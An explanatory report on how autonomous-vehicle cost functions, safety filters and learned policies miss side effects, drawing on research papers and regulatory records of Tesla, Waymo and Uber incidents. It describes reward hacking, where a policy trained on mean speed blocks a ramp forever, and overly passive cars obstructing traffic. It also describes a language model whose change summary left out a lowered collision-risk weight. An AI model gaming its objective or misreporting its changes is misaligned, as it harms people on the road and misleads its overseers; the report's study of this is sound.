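0.5v + v²/12 ≤ v

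The highest safe speed is 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. If the pedestrian stands 1 metre from the path, no moving car passes the test. A car using a filter with these assumptions could hardly drive down a street with a narrow pavement. A designer can assume that people usually stay on the pavement, but then the guarantee no longer covers somebody who steps off it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

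Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, deals with this by stating what a car may reasonably assume about others. Its aim is that the car never causes a crash, which is weaker than never being in one. For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}

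Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front one. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at no more than b_max, and that the rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder. For a stationary obstacle and no acceleration during the response time, the formula reduces to the braking-distance formula above.

The safe distance depends heavily on the values the designer chooses. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 58 metres when b_min is 4 m/s² and 30 metres when it is 6 m/s². The 32.5-metre gap in the earlier motorway example is therefore unsafe at the lower b_min and safe at the higher one. A higher b_min allows shorter gaps, but it also commits the car to braking harder, which affects the driver behind it.

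### What the guarantee depends on

A filter proves that the car is safe in a model. Suppose a filter assumes braking at 2 m/s² with no delay, so it lets the car travel at 10 m/s when an obstacle is 25 metres away. The table shows the car's speed at the collision if it then brakes fully but one assumption is wrong.

| What is different in reality | Speed at collision |
|---|---|
| The brakes respond 0.5 s late | 4.5 m/s |
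| The brakes slow the car at only 1.6 m/s² | 4.5 m/s |
| The obstacle is 23 m away | 2.8 m/s |
| The obstacle is a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1 m/s | 3.6 m/s |

These errors concern the car's dynamics, its perception and the behaviour of others. A designer can allow for each of them with a larger margin, but the car then has to drive more slowly. No margin helps if the sensors miss the pedestrian altogether, because the filter then has nothing to check against.

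### A learned driver with a rule-based brake

*A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework Combining Machine Learning and Rule-based Algorithms* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) tests a rule-based emergency brake that can override a neural network's throttle control during a left turn across oncoming traffic in the CARLA simulator. The rule estimates when each car will reach the point where their paths cross by dividing its distance from that point by its speed. If the network-controlled car does not have enough time to go first, the rule calculates its braking distance and applies the brakes when needed to stop it before the crossing point.

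The reward included terms for speed, comfort and staying on the path, and subtracted 25 points whenever the emergency brake took over. After 1.2 million time steps of training, the network could turn ahead of the other car when there was time, and otherwise slowed down to let it pass, in one case stopping briefly. It did this without triggering the emergency brake.

Aksjonov and Kyrki then trained a second network without the 25-point penalty. When the car had to give way, it kept driving until the emergency brake stopped it. The filter prevented a crash this time, but the car braked abruptly and had to accelerate from a standstill. A filter can therefore make a learned policy worse, because training gives the policy no incentive to avoid a danger that the filter always prevents. The penalty restores that incentive, so even a hard limit may need a penalty beside it to produce a good approach.

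The evidence for safety is limited. Aksjonov and Kyrki plot four runs and give no collision rate or average crossing time, so their study cannot show how much the filter improves safety or reduces progress. Jayaraman and colleagues report these figures for their crosswalk simulations, but their controller used model-based planning rather than a learned policy.

The left-turn test was also favourable to the filter, because the program received both cars' exact positions and speeds, and the other car kept a nearly steady speed. The arrival estimate depends on that steady speed. An oncoming car 50 metres away at 10 m/s should arrive in 5 seconds, but if it accelerates at 3 m/s² it arrives in 3.3. A learned car that needs 3 seconds to clear the crossing point would then have a margin of about 0.3 seconds instead of 2. Aksjonov and Kyrki acknowledge that the scene was simple and that the method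 relies on an accurate safety controller.

### A stopped car meets every distance limit

All these filters limit how close the car may come to something, but none requires it to move. A car that stays on a ramp forever, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment, satisfies the braking-distance rule, the barrier function and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A multiplier λ on collisions has no effect either, because the stopped car never collides. λ therefore falls to zero and leaves only the task cost, which may be what made the car stop.

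The designer could add a limit on delay, for example that no car may hold up others on the ramp for more than 30 seconds. But this limit can conflict with the distance limit. Suppose traffic on the main road travels at 20 m/s with gaps of 40 metres. With b_min = 4 m/s² and the other numbers as before, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires about 40 metres both in front of and behind the merging car, or roughly 86 metres including a 5-metre car, so no gap is long enough. The car must either break one of the limits or rely on somebody to make room, and the designer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority. The designer can notice such a conflict during training. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often means its limit is impossible to meet.

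Limits also cover only the effects that somebody has written down. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, the room contains a vase, but the robot gets no penalty for hitting it, so it can break the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety record.

Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the problem, because a designer who can forget a term in the reward can also forget a limit. They reply that designers could learn limits from human data, as others have learned rewards, and conjecture that limits would transfer between tasks more easily. A rule against striking people, for example, is useful whatever a robot is building. Transfer is plausible for limits on collisions, which are unwanted on almost any trip, but less plausible for limits on delay, because how long a car may reasonably hold up others depends on whether it is merging, parking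 or letting somebody cross.

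## Can human driving or human feedback supply what the cost omits?

People avoid many harms that no cost function includes, and they complain about other harms. To use that knowledge, a designer can keep the learned policy close to a known way of driving, learn a penalty from feedback, treat the written reward as a clue to the intended one, or let a language model adjust the weights when a passenger asks.

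### Staying close to a reference policy

A reference policy is a known, acceptable way of driving. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the car that stopped on the ramp achieved a high mean speed by doing something human drivers rarely do. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this observation to define reward hacking. A designer chooses mean speed as a proxy objective because, in ordinary traffic, speeds are high when commutes are short. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true objective over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy.

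The correlation depends on whose driving supplies the data. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between mean speed and their true objective across whole drives by policies they had trained. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation across individual moments under a reference policy that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model.

### Matching actions or matching states

One way to measure how close two policies are is to compare the probabilities they assign to each action in each state the car reaches. Another is to compare their occupancy measures, which are the shares of time each policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later moments given less weight.

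These measures can give very different results. Suppose a car waiting on a ramp decides every tenth of a second whether to move off, and the rest of its trip takes 20 seconds.

| | Reference policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving off at each decision | 2% | 0.2% |
| Average wait | 5 s | 50 s |
| Share of the trip spent waiting | 20% | 71% |

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. It equals the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared probability under the learned policy divided by the probability under the reference policy, minus 1. For the decision to move off or stay, χ² is about 0.017. For the shares of time spent waiting and driving, it is 1.65, about a hundred times as large. A penalty on actions would barely penalize the longer wait, because the policies differ by less than two percentage points at each decision.

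Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on differences in actions cannot guarantee an improvement in general. For almost any form of that penalty, there is some environment where a policy improves the penalised proxy score but does worse than the reference policy on the true objective. With occupancy measures, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Suppose the proxy gain is 0.9 and χ² is 1. If r is 0.8, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. If r is 0.4, the bound is slightly below zero, so performance on the true objective could get worse. The bound applies only if the reference policy has some chance of doing anything the learned policy does.

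During training, the program subtracts λ·√χ² from the proxy score. It can't calculate χ² directly in a complicated environment, so it trains a second network to distinguish the learned policy's driving from the reference policy's. The program uses this network's output to estimate how many times more often the learned policy gets into a situation than the reference policy does, and it reduces the reward accordingly.

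### Results on the ramp

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on the on-ramp task. The table gives values of the true objective in thousands. This objective is based on commute time, and values closer to zero are better. Each trained result is the median of five runs at the best penalty weight.

| Policy | True objective |
|---|---|
| Trained on mean speed alone | −57.38 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 |
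| Mean speed, with a χ² penalty on states | −2.18 |
| Mean speed, with a χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Mean speed, with a χ² penalty on states and actions together | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 |

The penalties stopped the car from blocking the ramp, although no one had specified that blocking a ramp was bad. Training on the true objective improved on the reference policy, and the best penalty achieved 84% of that improvement. But the penalty on actions achieved 73%, and the penalty on states alone barely improved on the reference policy. The insulin task provides stronger evidence for using occupancy measures, because there the penalty on actions did slightly worse than the reference policy and the penalty on states and actions together did much better.

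The result also depended on the penalty weight. These are the results for the penalty on states and actions together:

| λ | True objective (median) | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 | 0.29 |

Doubling λ from 0.00001 to 0.00002 changed the typical outcome from a blocked ramp to a successful merge. The large standard deviation at 0.00002 means at least one of the five runs still went badly.

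Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best λ by looking at the true objective, which a designer usually can't measure. The λ recommended under their theory depends on r, and when r is close to zero it is 0.0002, the largest value they tested. A designer who used that value to be safe would get about a third of the possible improvement. The reference policy also imitated a car-following formula instead of recorded human drivers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real human driving.

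### Planning for the worst true objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true objective that has correlation r with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If g is the proxy gain, the worst-case true gain is

r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

Any true objective in this set has one part that follows the proxy and another that is unrelated to it. In the worst case, the unrelated part penalises exactly the ways the learned policy differs from the reference policy. The formula subtracts g² from χ² because the first term already counts the part of this difference that produced the proxy gain.

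With the earlier numbers (a proxy gain of 0.9, χ² of 1 and r of 0.8), the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.375 to 0.46. If r is 0.4, both bounds are just below zero.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues' on traffic, the COVID response, insulin treatment, a small grid world and language model training. Liu's method did better in the worst case, which it optimises, but they describe it only as competitive on the true objective. It therefore protects better against an unlucky choice of proxy but doesn't clearly shorten commutes.

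Some of the protection came from better estimates. In Laidlaw and colleagues' program, the second network was trained too little, so the policy still reached some situations that the reference policy rarely or never visited. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly, the older method also did better in the worst case.

Their worst-case scores exclude drives with situations the reference policy never visits, and they separately report how often these occur. The true objective could be arbitrarily bad in those situations, because the correlation does not constrain it there.

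They also tried a version that assumes the true objective is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. This version lost some of its advantage when they evaluated it with features missing from training, although it still had the best average score at some levels of correlation. The general version's performance hardly changed. The general version is more suitable for repairing an omission, because a list of known features can have the same gaps as the original cost function.

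### Learning a penalty within a fixed loss

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider a deployed system that starts with no information about its side effects. The system collects feedback, learns a model that predicts the penalty for a side effect in situations it hasn't encountered, and plans again with that penalty included.

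This approach keeps the side-effect penalty separate from the task cost. The system first finds the best expected result for its task. The designer then sets a slack, the largest acceptable loss of expected task performance, and the system minimises the side effect without exceeding it. Constrained reinforcement learning instead limits the side effect first and then optimises the task within that limit.

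In the earlier puddle example, if the splash gets smaller as the car slows down, the slack determines the car's speed through the puddle:

| Slack | Speed through the puddle |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 14 m/s |
| 0.11 s | 13 m/s |
| 1 s | 9.9 m/s |
| 2.75 s | 7 m/s |

Slack has the same units as the task, so the designer doesn't need to convert wet coats into seconds. Slack can also select options that a penalty weight cannot. In the cyclist example, the fast pass takes 10 seconds, the slow pass 16 and waiting 20. If the car has to choose one option for every encounter, it chooses the slow pass with any slack from 6 seconds up to just under 10, although the slow pass was not optimal at any λ.

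But the slack applies to the expected result, so a car that is allowed to choose at random can again do better by sometimes passing fast and sometimes waiting, as it could under a limit on the average. With a slack of 6 seconds, it would pass fast 40% of the time.

Slack limits the passenger's loss but not the harm to others. With a slack of 1 second, the car still crosses at 9.9 m/s even if that soaks the pedestrian. Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method for effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, so it would not suit collisions. They also let the penalty depend on how much the user tolerates. The user of a household robot probably owns the rug it dirties, but the user of a car is the passenger, who doesn't get splashed.

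### Kinds of feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues consider several kinds of human feedback, and also exploration, in which the system tries actions and records what happens. The table shows how each applies to the puddle.

| Feedback | What the car can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty signals | How bad each splash was | Splashes that nobody noticed |
| Approval of actions | Whether a proposed speed is acceptable | Speeds it never proposed |
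| Corrections | A better speed than the one it chose | Harms the supervisor was too slow to correct |
| Demonstrations | How a careful driver crosses | Whether driving faster would have done any harm |
| Exploration | The effects of many different speeds | Harms that its sensors don't record |

Demonstrations are the safest to collect, but a driver who always slows down provides no examples of a splash. Exploration provides plenty, but only by letting the car splash people. Approval seems a good compromise for driving because a person can reject an action before the car carries it out. Nobody could do this ten times a second, though, so the person would have to judge whole manoeuvres.

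All these kinds of feedback require the car's state to include whatever causes the harm. The state in Canevaro and colleagues' planner, for example, has no entry for water. Suppose one in ten of the pedestrians a car passes is standing beside a puddle, and people report every splash. A car that can't detect puddles can't distinguish that pedestrian from the other nine, so a model that predicts the average penalty would assign each of the ten a tenth of the penalty for a splash. The car would then slow down for every pedestrian, even when the road is dry, or for none.

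The method also assumes that the harm appears immediately after the action. This is true of a splash but not of a traffic jam that forms behind the car a minute later.

When feedback is not enough, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose changing the surroundings instead of the policy. A person looks at examples of the system's planned behaviour and makes small changes that prevent the harm without interfering with the task. On a road, this might mean repairing the drain so that no puddle forms. This can work even where every route has a puddle, which learning from feedback cannot fix. But it requires authority over the road, which a car company usually lacks.

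### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it as treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations and inferring the intended reward from them. The method assumes that designers choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what they intend in those situations, but weak evidence of what they intend in others.

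Suppose a designer tested a car only on dry roads and wrote a reward that counts only time. The program initially assigns equal probability to two possible intentions: the designer cares only about time, or the designer also considers a splash as bad as a 10-second delay. Both intentions lead to the same driving on dry roads, so the written reward leaves them equally likely. When the car meets its first puddle, the expected penalty for a splash is half of 10, or 5 seconds. Slowing to 7 m/s adds only 2.75 seconds to the trip, so the car slows down if that prevents the splash.

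Now suppose the designer also tested the car on wet streets with pedestrians. A designer who cared about splashes would probably have noticed them and added a term. If such a designer had only a 10% chance of missing them, the probability that the designer cares would fall to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The expected penalty would then be 0.9 seconds, and the car would drive through at full speed.

The method therefore assumes that the program is given the situations the designer considered, and that the designer would have noticed bad behaviour in them. A designer who checked only the arrival times on the wet streets would mislead the program. The method also assumes that one of the candidate rewards matches the designer's true intention. If none of them has a term for splashing, the program can't infer one.

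Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method does not scale to large, complex settings, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Changing the reward of a system in service also requires extensive testing for new risks. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method better suited to safety-critical effects, which justify taking a car off the road for repairs.

### Asking a language model to change the weights

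Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, let passengers change the cost function using everyday speech. Their planner generates many random variations of a steering and acceleration plan, calculates the cost of each, and combines the variations into one plan, giving more influence to those with lower costs. It carries out the first action of that plan and repeats the process every tenth of a second. The cost has six adjustable weights, for speed, acceleration, steering angle, steering rate, distance from the planned path and collision risk.

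The language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives a description of the scene, the current weights and the passenger's request. It returns a whole number for each weight, a target speed and a plain-language description of the change. The passenger must approve the description before the new weights take effect, and can ask for further changes during the drive.

The instructions to the language model allow numbers from 0 to 10, but the range in the study's mathematical description starts at 1. A 0 would remove a term from the cost, even the term for collision risk. The language model cannot change a separate, very large penalty that applies when the estimated probability of a collision exceeds a threshold.

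Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested eight requests in a simulated merge from the nuPlan data. These are four of the results:

| Request | Target speed | Average speed | Average acceleration or braking | Average steering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger feels dizzy | 10 m/s | 3.33 m/s | 0.25 m/s² | 0.67 rad/s |
| Drive normally again | 10 m/s | 3.50 m/s | 0.22 m/s² | 0.62 rad/s |
| Be conservative | 10 m/s | 3.14 m/s | 0.28 m/s² | 0.71 rad/s |
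| Very late, be quick | 20 m/s | 3.52 m/s | 0.28 m/s² | 0.85 rad/s |

The weights changed in sensible directions. For the dizzy passenger, the language model raised the penalties on acceleration and steering. Yet the car accelerated and steered more than it did after the request to drive normally. After the request for conservative driving, it accelerated and braked as hard on average as it did after the request to hurry. These results contradict the study's statement that requests for comfort led to lower acceleration and steering rates. The differences may be partly chance, because the planner uses random sampling and the study gives a single figure for each request with no measure of spread.

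The surrounding traffic limited the effect of any request. Doubling the target speed raised the average speed by only 0.02 m/s compared with normal driving, and every merge took between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds.

The description that the passenger approves can also leave out an important change. For the passenger who was very late, the language model gave speed a 9 and collision risk a 5. The planner's standard settings correspond to equal numbers, so the weight on collision risk fell by 44% relative to the weight on speed. The passenger learned only that the car would put speed first and still be cautious about safety.

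In a second scene, the car had to join a road where another driver would not make room. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues gave the language model two descriptions of the scene instead of a passenger's request. With the first, which put safety before progress, the car yielded but was slow to regain speed after merging. The second described a car that had already merged, with a clear road and no immediate risk of collision. With the weights from this description, the car collided with the other vehicle, because the description was false until the merge was complete. The large fixed penalty on probable collisions did not prevent this, and the researchers do not explain why. Switching from the first description to the second after the merge worked, but a person or a reliable perception system must decide when the merge is over.

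Language is a convenient way to adjust existing cost terms, but this system cannot add new ones. None of its six weights concerns splashing or the delay to other drivers. If a passenger asks the car not to splash anyone, the language model might lower the target speed to 7 m/s. The car would then take 71 seconds longer to cover a kilometre than it would at 14 m/s, whereas slowing down for a single puddle would add 2.75 seconds.

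### Harms that people cause or do not notice

A common objection to all these methods is that people are a poor standard. Human drivers splash pedestrians, follow too closely and pass cyclists with little room, and a car trained to drive like them will do the same.

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with this objection, because they show only that the learned policy will do at least as well as the reference policy when the bound is above zero. The guarantee also applies to the true objective as a whole, so a policy could save commuters a lot of time, splash more pedestrians than human drivers do, and still score better overall.

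Penalising departures from the reference policy can discourage better behaviour. Suppose one driver in a hundred slows down for a puddle. Counting only what drivers do at puddles, a policy that always slows down has a χ² of 1/0.01 − 1, or 99. A policy that always does something dangerous has the same χ² if one driver in a hundred does it. The penalty measures how unusual the behaviour is, whether it is courteous or reckless. If no driver in the data slows down, the guarantee doesn't cover a car that does.

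To build the reference policy only from drivers who slow down for puddles, a designer must already know that splashing is a problem, and could then add a penalty for it. The reference policy is most useful for harms that people avoid without thinking, such as stopping forever on a ramp.

Feedback can identify harms that are common in human driving, but only if somebody notices them. In the earlier example of a merge that delayed six drivers, a passenger looking in the mirror might notice the first driver braking but would probably not see the other five. With a penalty learned from that passenger's reports, the merge would still look worthwhile, as it does with a courtesy term that counts only the first driver.

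The other five drivers could report their delays, but they may not know which car caused them. Roadside cameras could measure the delays without relying on reports. But someone would first have to decide that delay to following traffic is worth measuring, and a designer who has decided that can add the delay directly to the cost function.

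## What do records of vehicles on public roads show?

When a carmaker finds a safety defect in cars on US roads, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In the report, the company explains what went wrong and how it will fix the problem. Government investigators may publish their own account after a serious crash or a series of incidents. Both kinds of record describe how real vehicles approached a stop sign, a school bus or a pedestrian.

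### Tesla's rolling stops

From October 2020, some Teslas could drive through a stop sign without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers 53,822 cars with a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. These cars could roll through a junction where every road has a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s). They could do this only if the driver had enabled the function, the car was already below that speed, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed a clear enough view and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

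The function saved little time. Braking to a stop from 2.5 m/s and accelerating back to that speed, both at 2 m/s², takes only 1.25 seconds longer than rolling through.

Tesla designed the cars to make rolling stops, so the behavior was not an oversight or a training failure. The report describes a function with explicit conditions and does not mention a cost weight or a learned controller.

After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the rolling-stop function through a software update due to begin reaching cars in early February. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function. A year later, it recalled 362,758 cars because the same software could behave unsafely around intersections, and Fortune (2023) lists failing to come to a complete stop among the examples. The second recall shows that disabling the function was not enough to ensure complete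 stops, but it does not show that the function was still active, because a car can fail to stop for many reasons.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights were off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to the combination of a design feature and a software update. The software was designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus and moved the taxi out of the way.

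These cars put children crossing the road at risk while making room for someone else, much as the courteous car made room by reversing into the path of the driver behind it.

Waymo's first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. After the update, avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The report does not specify whether the priority was a cost weight or a fixed rule, or whether the controller was learned.

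The update did not end the violations. The Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 illegal passes in the 2025–26 school year, five of them after Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update, but this cannot explain incidents in 2026, such as one on 25 March reported in Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

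At least one later violation involved a human error, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary, but they show that false information can cause a car to pass a school bus even if its software gives the bus the right priority.

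On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

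These counts do not show whether the update reduced the rate of violations, because that depends on how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, and mentions that people in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen there by January 2026, but there were far fewer of them on the road.

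### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB crash report reconstructs the approach from the car's data. This table gives the main steps.

| Time before impact | Speed | How the software classified her | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle, outside the car's path | None |
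| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object, stationary | None |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, stationary | None |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Withhold emergency braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Plan a gradual slowdown and sound an alert |
| 0 s | 39.0 mph | | |

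The vehicle slowed slightly before the alert because it had a right turn planned. Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her movement, so it had difficulty predicting where she was going. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The one-second delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. Uber had added it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, it slowed gradually instead of braking fully to make the crash less severe.

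The delay and the jerk limit both affected the speed at impact. The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had begun braking then from a steady 43.2 mph, with braking limited to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³, it would have reached the point of impact at about 35 mph. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph.

The NTSB attributes the lack of emergency braking to these fixed limits and the timed delay, not to a learned policy or a cost weight. It says the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, and it lists Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

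Uber removed the delay, allowed full braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and made the software keep an object's movement history when its classification changed. It also kept Volvo's own emergency braking active during automated driving. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. In Volvo's simulations, its own system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. These results support the changes, but they come from the companies and assume particular conditions. Uber's road tests had resumed only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

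### Cars that wait or brake too much

Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms after it removed the delay, but it ran those tests at low speed, so they provide little evidence about faster roads. The NTSB's count of earlier incidents shows why a developer might worry about unnecessary braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count does not show how many of the test cars had braked unnecessarily or, without a comparable figure for human drivers, whether the rate was unusually high.

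Evidence from 2025 concerns cars that obstruct traffic. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports complaints that Waymos waited for minutes behind badly parked vehicles and hesitated too long when merging. Waymos apparently caused worse obstruction during a power cut in San Francisco that December. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), they stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Head Topics is a news aggregator, and it misreports the question put to the remote assistant in Austin, so its figures need confirmation.

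A car could block a street because it learned from its reward to stand still, because it is following a cautious rule, or because it is waiting for remote help. None of these reports identifies a learned policy as the cause.

Waymo (2022) said that it had made its cars drive more assertively and confidently. It rejected fixed rules such as always staying 40 cm from other objects, because cars in dense cities have to pass through tighter spaces, and said that its software adapted to each situation instead. Its objection illustrates the problem with hard limits, which can rule out ordinary driving if they require too much clearance.

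By 2025 Waymo was describing its aim as "confidently assertive" driving. Product director Chris Ludwick explained that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, according to a Wall Street Journal excerpt reprinted by Human Progress. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes one change: a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck could now cross a double line to get around it.

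More assertive driving also changes how a car treats pedestrians. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes Waymos that began to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. Jayaraman and colleagues' simulated controller did something similar because of its cost function, but Waymo's cars may do it for a different reason. In an interview broadcast by WUKY (2025), the presenter also mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

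Waymo reports that, over 100 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. That figure covers both the cautious and the assertive periods, so it does not measure the effect of the change. To measure that effect, Waymo would have to compare the two versions on similar roads and count blocked lanes, hard braking and close passes as well as serious crashes.

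The recall report attributes the school-bus violations to the change in prediction. It does not mention a general increase in assertiveness, so it does not support linking the violations to the assertive driving that also attracted attention in the second half of 2025.

### Several causes for the same behaviour

An official statement of cause does not always establish whether the objective or the model of the world was at fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymos that could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Wrong priorities are a fault in the objective, whether engineers express them as weights or as rules, but correcting them would not fix a failure to recognise the zone, which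 is a fault in the model of the world.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymos on faster roads that might slow down, but not stop, after detecting a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross. A penalty that is too small could cause this behaviour, but so could an underestimate of the depth or a rule with the wrong threshold.

A simplified school-bus example shows why it is difficult to separate these causes. Suppose the penalty for waiting is 10 if the car is blocking the bus and 0 otherwise, while the penalty for driving past is 4. The optimal policy is to drive past if the probability of blocking the bus is above 40%. If a software update raises the estimated probability from 30% to 50%, the car will drive past instead of waiting. Engineers could make it wait again by raising the penalty for driving past to 6, which raises the threshold to 60%.

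| Penalty for passing | Old prediction (30%) | New prediction (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wait | Pass |
| 6 | Wait | Wait |

The car switches from waiting to passing only with both the new prediction and the low penalty, so correcting either one prevents the switch in this encounter. Even with the penalty raised, the car still drives past if the software estimates a 70% chance of blocking another bus, because waiting then has a cost of 7. A hard limit against passing would prevent that. The recall report does not specify whether Waymo's software compares costs in this way, and someone watching from the pavement could not tell.

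An outsider cannot fill in the table for a real car, because that requires rerunning the same encounter with only the prediction or the penalty changed. Developers rarely publish their cost functions, and comparing software releases is a poor substitute because each release can change many things. Waymo's November update, for example, included other improvements around school buses as well as the change in priority.

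Public records also miss many side effects. The school bus in the January incident carried cameras that photograph vehicles failing to stop, which makes these violations relatively easy to document. When a vehicle splashes a pedestrian or frightens a cyclist, there may be no record.

### Disclosures that would identify the cause

Developers could make attribution possible without releasing all their software. The most useful disclosures would be:

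- **The decision log:** what the car detected and predicted, which manoeuvres it considered, and how each scored on every cost term or rule.
- **The changes between releases:** which weights, rules and prediction methods differed, and which parts of the controller were learned.
- **Controlled reruns:** the recorded encounter simulated again with one component changed at a time, including how other road users respond to the car's new path.
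- **Exposure and outcomes:** the number of relevant encounters under each release, with violations, hard braking, blocked traffic and rear-end collisions counted in the same way.

For a learned policy, the developer would also need to disclose the reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions used in training. Unless the policy takes the reward weights as an input, testing a different weight would also require retraining it, preferably several times, to separate the weight's effect from chance differences between training runs.

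A regulator could request this material without making it public. NHTSA already asks companies for information during investigations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which it sent to Waymo a week before the company filed its recall report, NHTSA said it would try to establish the scope of the school-bus problem and find similar incidents. It could request controlled reruns of those incidents in the same way.
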